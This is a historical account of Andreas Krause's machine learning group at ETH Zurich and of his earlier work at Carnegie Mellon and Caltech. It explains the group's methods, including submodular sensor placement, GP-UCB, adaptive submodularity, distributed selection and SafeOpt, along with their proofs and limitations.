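# Andreas Krause's Learning and Adaptive Systems Group at ETH Zurich: Founding and History

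## Before Zurich: doctoral work at Carnegie Mellon and the Caltech years (2004–2011)

The Learning and Adaptive Systems Group is a machine learning research group in the computer science department of ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. Andreas Krause, a German computer scientist, has led it since 2011. The group works on what Falling Walls' *Andreas Krause* (2022), a short profile from a Berlin science foundation, calls "reliable data-driven decision making under uncertainty". It studies how machines that can make only a few measurements or trials should choose them, and tries to prove how good the choices are. Krause assembled much of the mathematics for this before the group existed, at Carnegie Mellon and Caltech, starting from the narrower-sounding question of where to put sensors.

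Krause received a diploma in computer science and mathematics from the Technical University of Munich in 2004, according to L4DC's conference biography, *Andreas Krause*. He first came across machine learning there and went to Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh to understand its principles better, according to the ETH Board's *Mastermind of active machine learning* (2021). Carlos Guestrin supervised his doctorate, which Krause finished in 2008 with the thesis *Optimizing Sensing: Theory and Applications*. In 2009 he became an assistant professor at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) in Pasadena.

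### Choosing a few sensors out of many

A water utility that wants to catch contamination early has to choose where to put its sensors, because it can't afford one at every junction of its network. Around 2009, one such sensor cost more than $13,000. The value $F(A)$ of having sensors at a set of places $A$ might be the number of people an early warning would protect, or how much the readings reveal about a temperature field. The task is to find the set of at most $k$ places with the highest $F$. Trying every set is hopeless. A benchmark network from 2006 had 12,527 nodes, and there are more than $10^{63}$ ways to choose 20 of them.

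The greedy algorithm is about the simplest alternative. It places the sensors one at a time, each where it adds the most to those already placed, and never revises a choice.

The greedy algorithm's early choices can keep it from finding the best set. Suppose sensor A covers pipes {1, 2, 3, 4}, sensor B covers {1, 2, 5}, sensor C covers {3, 4, 6}, and there is money for two sensors. The algorithm takes A first because it covers the most pipes. After that, B would add only pipe 5 and C only pipe 6, so either choice brings the total to five pipes. B and C together would have covered all six.

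The loss is small here, and for this kind of problem it can never be very large. Coverage is *submodular*, which means that it has diminishing returns: adding an item to a larger set helps no more than adding it to a smaller set contained in it. B is worth three pipes by itself and one pipe once A is in place. In symbols, for any sets $S \subseteq T$ and any item $s$ outside $T$,

$$F(S \cup \{s\}) - F(S) \;\ge\; F(T \cup \{s\}) - F(T).$$

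George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 what this buys. If $F$ is submodular, if it is zero for the empty set, if adding an item never lowers it, and if the only constraint is the number of items $k$, then

$$F(A_{\text{greedy}}) \;\ge\; \left(1 - \left(\tfrac{k-1}{k}\right)^{k}\right) F(A_{\text{best}}) \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right) F(A_{\text{best}}),$$

and $1 - 1/e$ is about 63%. The reasoning is short. At any step, adding the whole of the best set to the current one would close the gap to the best value. By diminishing returns, the separate gains of those $k$ items sum to at least the gap, so at least one of them closes $1/k$ of it, and the greedy algorithm takes an item at least as good as that one. After $k$ steps at most a fraction $(1 - 1/k)^k$ of the original gap is left, which is always below $1/e$. For two sensors the floor is 75%, and in the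 example above the algorithm reached 5 out of 6, or 83%.

The conditions matter when a utility is worried about sabotage. An attacker who knows where the sensors are will strike where detection is slowest, so the utility should maximise worst-case performance instead of the average, and worst-case performance may not have diminishing returns. Suppose an attack can come in the north or the south. A northern sensor detects a northern attack at once but never detects a southern one, and a southern sensor does the reverse. A sensor in the middle detects either attack, but only after many hours. With two sensors to place, the greedy algorithm puts the first in the middle, because no other single location improves the worst case. That leaves only one sensor for the two ends, although one at each end would detect either attack at once.

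Krause and his co-authors answered this in 2008 with an algorithm called Saturate. It sets a trial target level, caps the credit for each scenario at that level, and runs the greedy algorithm on the capped total, which does have diminishing returns. A binary search then adjusts the target. With 25 sensors on a water network, Saturate's worst-case detection time was 60% lower than the best found by simulated annealing, a standard randomised search.

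### Sensors for a temperature field

Coverage treats a sensor as seeing everything within its range and nothing outside it. A thermometer isn't like that. It says a lot about the air nearby, less about the next room, and two thermometers together may pin down a spot that neither could predict alone. Guestrin, Krause and Singh, in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, a conference paper of 2005, therefore replaced the fixed range with a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of an unknown function that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. The model treats the temperatures at all places as jointly normally distributed, and a function $K$, the kernel, gives the covariance between any two places. After readings at a set $A$, the remaining variance at a place $y$ is

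$$\sigma^2_{y|A} = K(y,y) - \Sigma_{yA}\,\Sigma_{AA}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{Ay},$$

where the $\Sigma$ terms collect the covariances between the places named in their subscripts. The readings themselves do not appear in the formula. Only the positions do, so a planner with a given kernel can work out the whole layout before buying a sensor.

What should the planner maximise? The usual practice was to put each new sensor where the variance was highest. This amounts to looking for the set of sensors with the greatest joint entropy, that is, the set most uncertain about each other's readings. Such sensors end up far apart, and in a room far apart means along the walls, where half of what a sensor could reveal lies outside the room. Guestrin and his students wanted sensors that are informative about the places *without* sensors. Their criterion was the mutual information between the chosen places $A$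 and the rest, $V \setminus A$:

$$\mathrm{MI}(A) = H(V \setminus A) - H(V \setminus A \mid A),$$

with $H$ for entropy. This is the drop in uncertainty about the unobserved places once the readings at $A$ come in. A greedy step then adds the place $y$ with the largest $H(y \mid A) - H(y \mid \bar{A})$, where $\bar A$ is everything not yet chosen apart from $y$. The first term favours places that the existing sensors predict badly. The subtracted term is small for places that the remaining locations predict well, which pulls the choice away from the walls.

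The journal version, by Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, credits the criterion to the statisticians William Caselton and James Zidek, who had proposed it in 1984; the 2005 paper had presented it as new. What was new was the analysis. Deciding whether some set of $k$ places reaches a given mutual information is NP-complete, so nobody expects an exact method that stays fast as the number of places grows. Mutual information does have diminishing returns, which suggests the greedy algorithm, but it breaks one of the other conditions. With a sensor at every place there is no "rest" left to learn about, and the value falls back to zero. Krause and colleagues got round this by noticing that the 1978 proof only needs $F$ to keep rising for sets of up to $2k$ items. If the grid of possible places is fine enough, and the sensors have some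 measurement noise, adding a sensor to a set of that size can lower the mutual information by at most a small $\varepsilon$, and the guarantee becomes

$$\mathrm{MI}(A_{\text{greedy}}) \;\ge\; (1 - 1/e)\,(\mathrm{MI}(A_{\text{best}}) - k\varepsilon).$$

By 1992 Caselton himself had turned against mutual information. It requires an accurate model of every location, which a small pilot study may not provide, whereas entropy requires one only at the chosen locations. In response, the 2008 paper argues that methods for estimating such models had improved, and it reports experiments on two data sets. The first contained temperatures from 46 sensors at Intel's laboratory in Berkeley, with three days for fitting the model and two for testing it. The second contained daily rainfall from 167 regions of Washington and Oregon between 1949 and 1994. In almost all the comparisons, placements chosen by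 mutual information predicted the held-out temperatures better than those chosen by entropy, and with fewer sensors. On the rainfall data, entropy often needed several extra sensors to predict as well. Mutual information did not always beat other classical design criteria. A method from experimental design did slightly better on a subsample of 111 rainfall regions, though worse on the full set of 167.

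Caselton's worry about the model was still fair. With a simpler kernel, in which correlation depends only on distance, Krause and colleagues needed 40 temperature sensors to fit a model about as good as a more flexible kernel gave with 10. The 63% guarantee applies to the model's mutual information, so it becomes less useful as the model gets worse.

The 63% guarantee is very pessimistic. When choosing up to five of 16 places in the Berkeley data, a problem small enough to bound the optimum closely, the greedy algorithm was never more than 5% below the best value.

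### A chair, a water network and the blogs

Choosing sensor positions this way also made a posture-sensing chair much cheaper. An earlier research chair had recognised ten sitting postures with 82% accuracy, using sensors that cost about $6,000. In 2007, Bilge Mutlu, Krause, Guestrin and two co-authors looked for the few positions on the seat that would leave the least uncertainty about posture, and put sensors there. In a user study, their chair was 81% accurate with sensors that cost about $100. The 63% floor needs extra assumptions here, because information about one chosen target, such as posture, does not always have diminishing returns. Krause and colleagues give a small example in which a sensor is useless alone but becomes useful once another is in place. The user study is therefore better evidence than the theory that the chair works.

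Computing time was also a problem for large networks. A plain greedy algorithm recalculates the gain of every remaining place at every step. Most of that work is unnecessary because, with diminishing returns, a place's gain never increases as other places are chosen. The algorithm can get the same result by keeping the old gains in a sorted list, recalculating only the top one, and accepting that place if it is still at the top afterwards.

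This lazy evaluation is the core of CELF (Cost-Effective Lazy Forward selection), which Krause, his fellow student Jure Leskovec, Guestrin and three others published in 2007 in "Cost-effective Outbreak Detection in Networks". They applied it to contaminants in water pipes and to news spreading between blogs. A good blog to read picks up big stories early, just as a well-placed sensor detects contamination early, and in both cases the tenth choice adds less than the first. According to the Allen School (2019), the computer science school at the University of Washington where Guestrin later taught, CELF ran about 700 times faster than a simple greedy algorithm. The speed-up varies with the problem; on a water network with 12,527 nodes and 3.6 million simulated contaminations, placing 20 sensors took about one hour instead of 30. In the Battle of the Water Sensor Networks, a 2006 competition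 among 13 teams that used this network, the entry from Krause's team scored 24% higher than the runner-up.

When the algorithm was limited by the number of blogs it could choose, it picked famous ones with thousands of posts. Limited instead by the number of posts a reader would have to get through, it picked little-known blogs that summarise others, and caught the same share of stories with 1,500 posts instead of 10,710. In 2019 SIGKDD, the data mining group of the Association for Computing Machinery, gave the outbreak paper its Test of Time Award.

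### GP-UCB: looking for the highest point

At Caltech, Krause worked on Bayesian optimisation, which uses a probabilistic model to choose each trial in a search for the best input of an unknown function. The goal might be to find the warmest spot in a building or the best setting of a robot's gait. Trials are noisy and limited in number, so each result should guide the next trial. A sensor plan for a Gaussian process can be complete before the first reading arrives, but in Bayesian optimisation, planning every trial in advance would waste most of them on regions that earlier results would have shown to be poor. Several rules of thumb worked well in practice, but nobody had proved how fast they converged.

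Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, supplied such a proof for a rule they named GP-UCB, for "Gaussian process upper confidence bound". Niranjan Srinivas and Krause were at Caltech, Sham Kakade at the University of Pennsylvania and Matthias Seeger at Saarland University; the conference version appeared in 2010. In round $t$, the rule tries the point

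$$x_t = \arg\max_{x} \;\; \mu_{t-1}(x) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\sigma_{t-1}(x),$$

where $\mu_{t-1}(x)$ is the value that the Gaussian process predicts at $x$ after the earlier trials, $\sigma_{t-1}(x)$ is the standard deviation of that prediction, and $\beta_t$ sets how much the uncertainty counts. The sum is a confidence bound: an upper limit that the true value respects with high probability, given the model's assumptions. Say a well-tested setting has a predicted value of 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a barely tested one has a predicted value of 4 with a standard deviation of 1. With a multiplier of 3 the upper bounds are 6.5 and 7, so GP-UCB tries the barely tested setting. If the result is poor, the bound there drops and the search goes back to the familiar setting. Two simpler rules fail in opposite ways. Always taking the highest prediction tends to get stuck on a minor peak,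 and always taking the highest uncertainty maps the whole function, valleys included.

The measure of success is regret. If $x^*$ is the best point, a trial at $x_t$ costs $f(x^*) - f(x_t)$, and $R_T$ is the sum of these losses over $T$ trials. For a finite set $D$ of possible points, Srinivas and colleagues set $\beta_t = 2\log(|D|\,t^2\pi^2/6\delta)$ and proved that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for every $T$,

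$$R_T \le \sqrt{C_1\, T\, \beta_T\, \gamma_T}, \qquad C_1 = \frac{8}{\log(1 + \sigma^{-2})}.$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance and $\gamma_T$ is the largest amount of information that any $T$ observations could give about the function. If $\gamma_T$ grows slowly, the average loss per trial shrinks to zero. The best point tried so far is at least as good as the average, so its value approaches the optimum.

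The proof has three steps. First, the choice of $\beta_t$ makes the confidence bounds hold at all points and in all rounds simultaneously with probability $1 - \delta$. Second, when they hold, the chosen point's upper bound is at least $f(x^*)$, because otherwise $x^*$ would have had the higher upper bound and been chosen. The loss in that round is therefore at most the width of the confidence interval at the chosen point, $2\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(x_t)$. Third, a trial at an uncertain point yields a lot of information, but the total gained, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \log(1 + \sigma^{-2}\sigma_{t-1}^2(x_t))$, cannot exceed $\gamma_T$, so large losses can't continue for long.

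The remaining step is to show that $\gamma_T$ is small, and it uses ideas from the thesis. Finding the most informative set of $T$ points is another intractable search over sets. But information about the whole function has diminishing returns and never falls when a point is added, so the 63% guarantee holds without the adjustments that the sensor papers needed. Those papers had used the guarantee mainly to show that the greedy set is nearly as good as the best set, though they also pointed out that it gives an upper bound on the value of the best set. Srinivas and colleagues needed that bound, which implies that $\gamma_T$ is at most $1/(1 - 1/e)$, or about 1.6, times the information that the greedy algorithm collects. The greedy algorithm measures wherever the variance is highest, the same rule that put sensors along the walls in Berkeley. That rule placed thermometers poorly, but here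 it only has to be easy to analyse, because nobody has to run it on a real function.

The analysis gives a growth rate of $\gamma_T$ for each common kernel. For linear functions of $d$ variables, $\gamma_T$ grows like $d \log T$. For the squared exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions, it grows like $(\log T)^{d+1}$, so regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ times a power of $\log T$. Earlier results that assumed only a limit on the function's steepness had regret growing like $T^{(d+1)/(d+2)}$, which in ten dimensions is nearly as fast as $T$. The improvement appears only in the long run, though. In ten dimensions, the power of the logarithm alone exceeds a million after a million trials, so the bound is not useful at that point.

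The first theorem also assumes that the function is a random draw from the model's Gaussian process. Another theorem drops this assumption and covers any fixed function that is smooth enough as measured by the kernel, but its confidence bounds are much wider and its rate is weaker.

Srinivas and colleagues tested GP-UCB on artificial functions, on the Berkeley temperatures, and on speeds from 357 traffic sensors along a Californian highway, where the task was to find the most congested stretch. It matched the best of the older rules of thumb each time but did not clearly beat them. It also did better on the artificial functions with $\beta_t$ cut to a fifth of its theoretical value, so the provable version was more cautious than necessary. The paper's contribution was the proof, which is mostly what other researchers took from it. When the paper won the Test of Time Award at the International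 Conference on Machine Learning, ICML (2020) quoted committee members who pointed to later papers that use its lemmas and to its influence on the automatic tuning of deep learning systems. A 2012 follow-up, *Parallelizing Exploration–Exploitation Tradeoffs with Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, extended the method to trials that run in batches or whose results arrive late. The Zurich group later used the same confidence bounds in SafeOpt, its method for optimising without unsafe trials.

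### American grants and a post on two continents

The GP-UCB paper acknowledges funding from the US Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and Germany's Excellence Initiative, as well as a gift from Microsoft. Krause also held a 2009 research grant from the Okawa Foundation for "Rigorous and Scalable Approaches for Optimized Information Gathering", which Caltech announced in January 2010 (Pourbahrami, 2010, *Andreas Krause is a Recipient of the 2009 Okawa Foundation Research Grant*). He was lead investigator on an NSF project, *Community-based Sense & Respond*, about detecting earthquakes with sensors that ordinary people keep at home.

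The largest commitment was an NSF CAREER award, the foundation's most prestigious grant for junior faculty. Ticehurst (2010) reported the five-year award that February in *Professor Krause Receives NSF CAREER Award*. In the proposal, "Coping with the Data Deluge", Krause promised methods for getting the most useful information out of massive data sets. The project's final report, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, lists adaptive submodularity as a main outcome. This concept extends diminishing returns to choices that depend on earlier observations.

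Krause left Caltech before the five years were up. He joined ETH Zurich in 2011, but the two posts seem to have overlapped. According to the biography for a 2014 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Adaptive Submodularity*, he led the Zurich group from 2011 and was at Caltech until 2012. In May 2012, when Microsoft Research named him one of that year's seven Faculty Fellows, Carnegie Mellon University (2012) still described him as an assistant professor at both Caltech and ETH.

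## The start at ETH Zurich and the first European grant (2011–2017)

Krause's new post at ETH was a tenure-track assistant professorship, according to *Andreas Krause*, a biography on the recorded-talks website VideoLectures. Such a post can become permanent after a review. The ETH Board's account of Krause's career mentions the move from Caltech but does not explain it. In 2012 ETH's students gave Krause the Golden Owl, their teaching award.

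Some of Krause's doctoral students finished at Caltech after he had moved to ETH. Caltech's list of the theses he advised there, *Krause, R. Andreas*, has two doctorates from 2013 and one from 2014. The last was Matthew Faulkner's, on detecting earthquakes with people's own phones and other devices. Faulkner (2014), in *Community Sense and Response Systems*, thanks Krause as adviser and Mani Chandy and Tom Heaton as co-advisers. Krause had been at ETH for about three years when Faulkner defended the thesis.

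In August 2014 the Zurich group advertised for a postdoctoral researcher. The advertisement, *Postdoctoral scholar position in Machine Learning at ETH Zurich* (Krause, 2014), listed three lines of research, none of them on safety: systems that learn by interacting with people and their surroundings; learning under limits on computation, communication, power or privacy; and submodularity.

### The SCADAPT grant

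In the 2012 call, Krause won a Starting Grant, which the European Research Council (ERC) gives to individual early-career researchers. The grant funded the project *Large-scale Adaptive Sensing, Learning and Decision Making* (SCADAPT). The EU's public record of the project, on CORDIS, lists an EU contribution of €1,499,900 and "Rainer Andreas Krause" as principal investigator. The project ran from 1 November 2012 to 31 October 2017, according to a copy of the record on Fabio Disconzi's website, which republishes EU project data.

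In the proposal, Krause returned to the "deluge of data" from his American CAREER award. He argued that methods based on diminishing returns, including his own, could not cope with phenomena that change over time and needed all the data in one place, which made them unsuitable for computing spread over many machines. He also argued that they were designed to gather data, not to make decisions with it. Krause promised to test new methods in community sensing (using sensors that ordinary people own), information retrieval and computational sustainability, which applies computing to environmental problems. In a 2014 talk, he gave monitoring biodiversity with drones as one application.

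### Choosing the next test after seeing the last result

The proposal was based on adaptive submodularity, which Krause and Daniel Golovin, then at Caltech, had introduced two years before the grant. A utility that installs sensors one at a time can use the next sensor to fill the gap if one turns out to be broken, which it can't do if it plans them all in advance. The solution to such a step-by-step problem is a *policy*, a rule that gives the next choice for every possible history of results. Golovin and Krause (2010) worked out when a greedy policy comes with a guarantee in *Adaptive Submodularity*.

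Each item $e$ has a hidden state, such as working or broken. $\Phi$ stands for the states of all the items together, and the planner knows its probability distribution. The items chosen so far and their observed states form a record $\psi$. The expected gain from choosing $e$ next is

$$\Delta(e \mid \psi) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(\mathrm{dom}(\psi) \cup \{e\}, \Phi) - f(\mathrm{dom}(\psi), \Phi) \;\big|\; \Phi \sim \psi\big],$$

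where $\mathrm{dom}(\psi)$ is the set of items in the record and $\Phi \sim \psi$ means that the hidden states agree with it. The function $f$ is adaptive submodular if

$$\Delta(e \mid \psi) \;\ge\; \Delta(e \mid \psi')$$

whenever $\psi'$ extends $\psi$ and does not yet contain $e$. An item's expected gain must never rise as more results come in, whatever those results are. If it is also never negative, a greedy policy with $k$ choices achieves on average at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63%, of the value of the best policy with $k$ choices. That is the old guarantee for fixed sets, but against a tougher rival, since the best policy can react to results too.

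Suppose, for example, that a patient has one of eight equally likely illnesses, numbered 1 to 8, and the value of a set of tests is the number of illnesses it rules out. Test A is positive for illnesses 1 to 4, test B only for 1 and 2, and test C only for 5 and 6. A always rules out four illnesses, while B and C each rule out three on average, so the greedy policy starts with A. If A is positive, B will rule out two of the remaining four illnesses and C none. If A is negative, C will rule out two and B none. B's expected gain therefore falls from three to either two or zero. If the doctor chooses B or C according to A's result, two possible illnesses always remain after two tests, whereas any two tests fixed in advance leave three on average.

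Golovin and Krause proved that ruling out hypotheses in this way is always adaptive submodular if the tests make no errors. They also proved that the greedy policy identifies the illness with an average number of tests at most $(\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1)^2$ times the lowest possible average, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely illness. This bound is weak. For eight equally likely illnesses, it allows an average of at least 28 yes-or-no tests, although seven are always enough if each rules out at least one illness. Golovin and Krause acknowledge that earlier analyses of the same greedy policy gave bounds with a logarithm instead of a squared logarithm, but they argue that their proof is easier to extend to other problems.

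The guarantee also depends on the probabilities. If errors in them distort the estimated gains by up to a factor of two, the 63% falls to 39%. It is also easy to misjudge whether a problem qualifies. In their 2010 conference paper, Golovin and Krause claimed adaptive submodularity for a form of viral marketing in which a company gives its product to one person at a time and sees only which of that person's direct contacts take it up. They retracted the claim in the journal version and gave a counterexample with three people. Suppose Ann always persuades Bob, and Bob persuades Cem nine times out of ten. After the company gives the product to Ann, Cem has a 90% chance of getting it anyway, so a free sample for Cem adds only 0.1 of a customer on average. If the company then gives a sample to Bob and sees that he has failed to persuade Cem, the expected gain from a sample for Cem rises to a whole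 customer. The claim does hold if the company sees the whole chain of persuasion after each gift.

### Selection on many machines

The greedy algorithm is hard to divide among computers because each choice depends on all the earlier ones. Coordinating the machines on every item takes $k$ rounds of communication to pick $k$ items, and $k$ may be in the tens of thousands. If each of $m$ machines instead picks $k/m$ items by itself, many of them may pick nearly the same items, and the result can be worse by a factor of about $m$.

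GreeDi, which the group first published in 2013, needs only two rounds. Mirzasoleiman, Karbasi and colleagues (2014), in *Distributed Submodular Maximization*, describe it in full:

1. Split the data among $m$ machines.
2. Run the greedy algorithm on each machine until it has chosen $k$ items from its own part.
3. Merge the $m$ selections.
4. Run the greedy algorithm again on the merged items to choose $k$ of them.
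5. Compare the result with the best selection from any single machine, and keep the better one.

Each machine picks as many items as the final answer needs, so if one machine's part of the data holds most of the good items, that machine can pick them all. The second greedy run removes the duplicates.

For an arbitrary split, the paper proves only that GreeDi achieves at least 63% of the best value, divided by $m$ or $k$, whichever is smaller. With 10 machines and 50 items, that is about 6%. Later work improved the bound, but not to a constant. In *The Power of Randomization*, Barbosa and colleagues (2015) constructed splits on which GreeDi performs poorly. Nearly every machine holds one valuable set and several decoys. The decoys are slightly larger and together cover everything in the valuable set, so the machine sends on the decoys instead. But decoys from different machines mostly cover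 the same elements, so they are largely redundant once merged. In one such case, with 101 machines and 110 sets to choose, the best choice covers 1,100 elements and GreeDi's covers 210.

A random split makes such arrangements unlikely. In 2015, Barbosa's team and Mirrokni and Zadimoghaddam each proved that GreeDi then achieves on average at least half of 63%, or about 32%, however many machines there are. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues had a stronger result for data with many near-duplicates. If swapping an item for a similar one changes the value only slightly, and every item in the best set has enough close neighbours, a random split will probably leave some machine with a good substitute for each, and the guarantee returns to 63%, less a small loss for the substitutions.

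The largest experiment used 80 million colour photographs, each 32 pixels square. The task was to pick 64 exemplars so that every photograph would be similar to at least one of them. Ten quad-core computers worked through 8,000 random parts of 10,000 images each, and no part took longer than two and a half hours. To avoid consulting the whole collection, the algorithm scored the images in each part only by how well they represented that part. GreeDi clearly beat the simpler distributed methods. The ordinary greedy algorithm was not run on all 80 million images, but on a sample of 10,000, GreeDi reached about 98% of its value.

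The survey *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (2026) describes GreeDi as nearly matching centralised performance under "mild regularity assumptions", but these assumptions are less mild when the data is split into thousands of parts. Mirzasoleiman and colleagues prove a theorem for the case where each image is evaluated using only the data in its own part. For 64 exemplars and 8,000 parts, its conditions require more than 150 million images. The theorem therefore does not cover their largest experiment, and the case for GreeDi at that scale is mostly empirical.

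### Streams and coresets

In 2014 Ashwinkumar Badanidiyuru, Mirzasoleiman, Karbasi and Krause published an algorithm for data streams that can be read only once. It keeps a set of items worth at least $1/2 - \varepsilon$ of the best possible value. It does not need the strong assumptions about how the stream arises that an earlier method by Krause and Ryan Gomes required.

The half comes from a simple threshold rule. Let $v$ be the best value that $k$ items can have. The rule keeps each item that would add at least $v/2k$ to those already kept, and stops at $k$ items. If it fills all $k$ places, the total is at least $v/2$. If it doesn't, each item it passed over from the best set would add less than $v/2k$. Together they would add less than $v/2$, so the kept items must be worth more than $v/2$. Nobody knows $v$ in advance, so the algorithm tries several guesses side by side, which lowers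 the guarantee by the small $\varepsilon$.

Exemplars give a good overview of a data set but aren't necessarily good for fitting a statistical model to it, because they don't show how common each kind of item is. A *coreset* is a small subset weighted to reflect this. For every model under consideration, the weighted error on the coreset is within a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the error on the full data. If $\varepsilon$ is 10%, the model that fits the coreset best has at most $1.1/0.9$, or about 1.22, times the lowest possible error on the full data. A plain random sample doesn't guarantee this. If 100 readings out of a million form a separate cluster, a random sample of 1,000 misses them all about 90% of the time. To build a coreset, an algorithm samples unusual points more often and gives them lower weights to compensate.

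Faulkner's thesis used coresets for earthquake detection. A phone has to learn its normal movements before it can recognise abnormal shaking, and it has little memory for this. *Community Sense and Response Systems* (2014), a magazine article about the same Caltech network, acknowledges ERC grant 307036 (SCADAPT). So at least part of the community sensing that Krause had promised took place in California.

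### The final report beside the papers

CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* states that the project's algorithms for parallel, distributed and streaming computation "outperform classical techniques by several orders of magnitude". The summary names no papers. The claim is presumably about speed, since GreeDi's selections usually scored slightly lower than the ordinary algorithm's.

Most of the measured speed-ups are smaller than "several orders of magnitude". Mirzasoleiman and colleagues timed GreeDi on 45.8 million visits to Yahoo's front page, using eight quad-core machines. The speed-up was almost proportional to the number of parts at first, then levelled off as the second greedy run took up most of the running time. With 32 cores in total, it could hardly have gone far beyond a factor of 32. Golovin and Krause found that the adaptive greedy policy ran about 4 to 40 times faster with lazy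 evaluation, which avoids recalculating gains that cannot matter. The streaming paper comes closest, with an algorithm about 100 times faster than earlier work. The phrase fits lazy evaluation for fixed sets better, and Golovin and Krause use it for that, but that result dates from 2007.

According to the summary, the project also developed new "surrogate functions" in response to the complaint that earlier methods gathered data without regard to decisions. A doctor may only need to know which treatment to give, and the value of tests for making that choice need not have diminishing returns. For example, the right treatment might depend on whether two independent, evenly balanced tests agree. Neither test is useful alone, but together they determine the treatment, so a greedy policy has no reason to start with either. A surrogate replaces this objective with one that does have diminishing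 returns. One such surrogate links every pair of possible conditions that call for different treatments, and counts the links cut when test results rule out a condition at either end. In this example, there are four conditions and four links. The first test cuts three links and the second cuts the last, so the doctor then knows what to prescribe. Golovin, Krause and a co-author had published this construction in 2010, so the idea predates the project, though the project may have added new surrogates.

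The summary lists recommender systems where the proposal listed information retrieval. It also leaves out phenomena that change over time, which earlier methods could not handle, according to the proposal. Adaptive submodularity does not handle them directly, because it assumes that each item's hidden state stays the same while the policy runs.

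## The second European grant and the turn to safe learning (2015–2024)

The group's 2014 job advertisement did not mention safety. A year later, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) introduced SafeOpt, a method that searches for a good setting without trying harmful ones. Yanan Sui and Joel Burdick were at Caltech, and Alkis Gotovos and Krause were at ETH. Their paper acknowledges the SCADAPT grant, so the first European project helped fund the result on which Krause built the second.

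Reinforcement learning, or learning to act by trying actions and observing their consequences and rewards, had its most famous successes in games such as Go, where a program can lose a million simulated games without harm. Robots and power plants rarely come with an accurate simulator, so part of the learning has to happen on the real machine, where exploration becomes "a dangerous proposition", as Krause wrote in a later project report, *Reliable Data-Driven Decision Making in Cyber-Physical Systems*. GP-UCB, the search rule from Krause's Caltech years, carries this risk because it is designed to treat a bad result only as a loss to average out. Sui and Burdick were working on electrical stimulation of injured spinal cords, where a bad choice of electrodes can cause pain and set back the patient's recovery.

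### SafeOpt step by step

The user of SafeOpt supplies at least one setting known to be safe, a limit $h$ below which the measured value must not fall, and a number $L$, the most that the function can change per unit of distance. A Gaussian process supplies a lower bound $\ell_t(x)$ and an upper bound $u_t(x)$ for every setting $x$. Each round then has four steps:

1. Update the bounds with the results so far. They may only tighten, never widen.
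2. Certify a new setting $x'$ as safe if some setting $x$ in the safe set satisfies $\ell_t(x) - L\,d(x, x') \ge h$, where $d$ is the distance between them.
3. Within the safe set, find the *expanders*, whose upper bounds are high enough that a test might certify something new, and the *maximisers*, which might still hold the best value.
4. Test whichever of these has the widest gap between its bounds.

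Suppose the safety limit is 0 and the function changes by at most 1 per unit. A tested setting at position 0 has a lower bound of 2. The function needs at least two units to fall to 0, so SafeOpt certifies every setting up to 2 units away as safe. It may then test position 1.5, where the bounds are still wide, say 0.5 and 4. If the true value there were 4, the safe set would stretch to position 5.5, which makes this setting an expander. If tests there raise the lower bound to 2.5, the safe set grows to position 4.

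The expanders matter because settings at the edge of the safe set are often mediocre. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always picks the certified setting with the highest upper bound. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it never tested the mediocre settings that would have let it certify better ones as safe.

Even SafeOpt can't cross an unsafe valley to a higher peak on the other side. Its target is therefore the best setting that it can reach from the start by certified steps, if it can learn each value to within an error $\varepsilon$. Sui and colleagues proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SafeOpt never tests a setting below the limit, and that it finds one within $\varepsilon$ of this target after at most $t^*$ trials, where $t^*$ is the smallest number satisfying

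$$\frac{t^*}{\beta_{t^*}\gamma_{t^*}} \;\ge\; \frac{C_1\,(|\bar R_0(S_0)| + 1)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $|\bar R_0(S_0)|$ is the number of settings reachable with perfect measurements, $\beta_t$ sets the width of the bounds, and $\gamma_t$ and $C_1$ are the information term and constant from the GP-UCB proof. Halving the permitted error takes at least four times as many trials.

The first tests of SafeOpt used artificial functions and recorded data. One data set contained film ratings, with the average rating as the safety limit. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* five stars, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the limit, while GP-UCB's fourth, *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, fell below it. The other data set came from 351 stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. In both cases, SafeOpt explored much of the reachable set and very rarely chose something unsafe.

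### Can anyone check the assumptions?

The proof requires the user's $L$ to be correct and the measurement noise to have a known limit. It also requires a bound $B$ on the function's squared *norm*, a number that measures how large and how wiggly the function is, judged by the Gaussian process's kernel. The bounds extend $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations either side of the prediction, with

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta).$$

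With a permitted failure probability of 1%, this comes to more than 300 standard deviations by the tenth trial, even if $B$ is zero and $\gamma_t$ is only 1. Bounds that wide would certify almost nothing as safe, so programmers have picked a multiplier by hand, usually 2, 3 or 4. Felix Berkenkamp, Angela Schoellig and Krause used 2 when they tuned the controllers of small flying robots in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015).

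The theorem does not cover a hand-picked multiplier. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University tested one in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). With a multiplier of 2, SafeOpt broke the safety limit in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on an artificial function. The team then switched to a newer formula, which gives valid bounds narrow enough to use. No run was unsafe when they supplied the function's true norm of 10. When they supplied 2.5 instead, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although a failure probability of 1% allows only about 100.

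The last figure, the norm, is the most troubling. Users can replace a rule of thumb with a valid formula, but the formula requires the norm, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive it from what an engineer would normally know about a machine. Guessing high doesn't solve the problem, because the bounds may become so wide that SafeOpt never leaves its starting point. Users can't find a good value by trial and error either, because those trials would also have to be safe.

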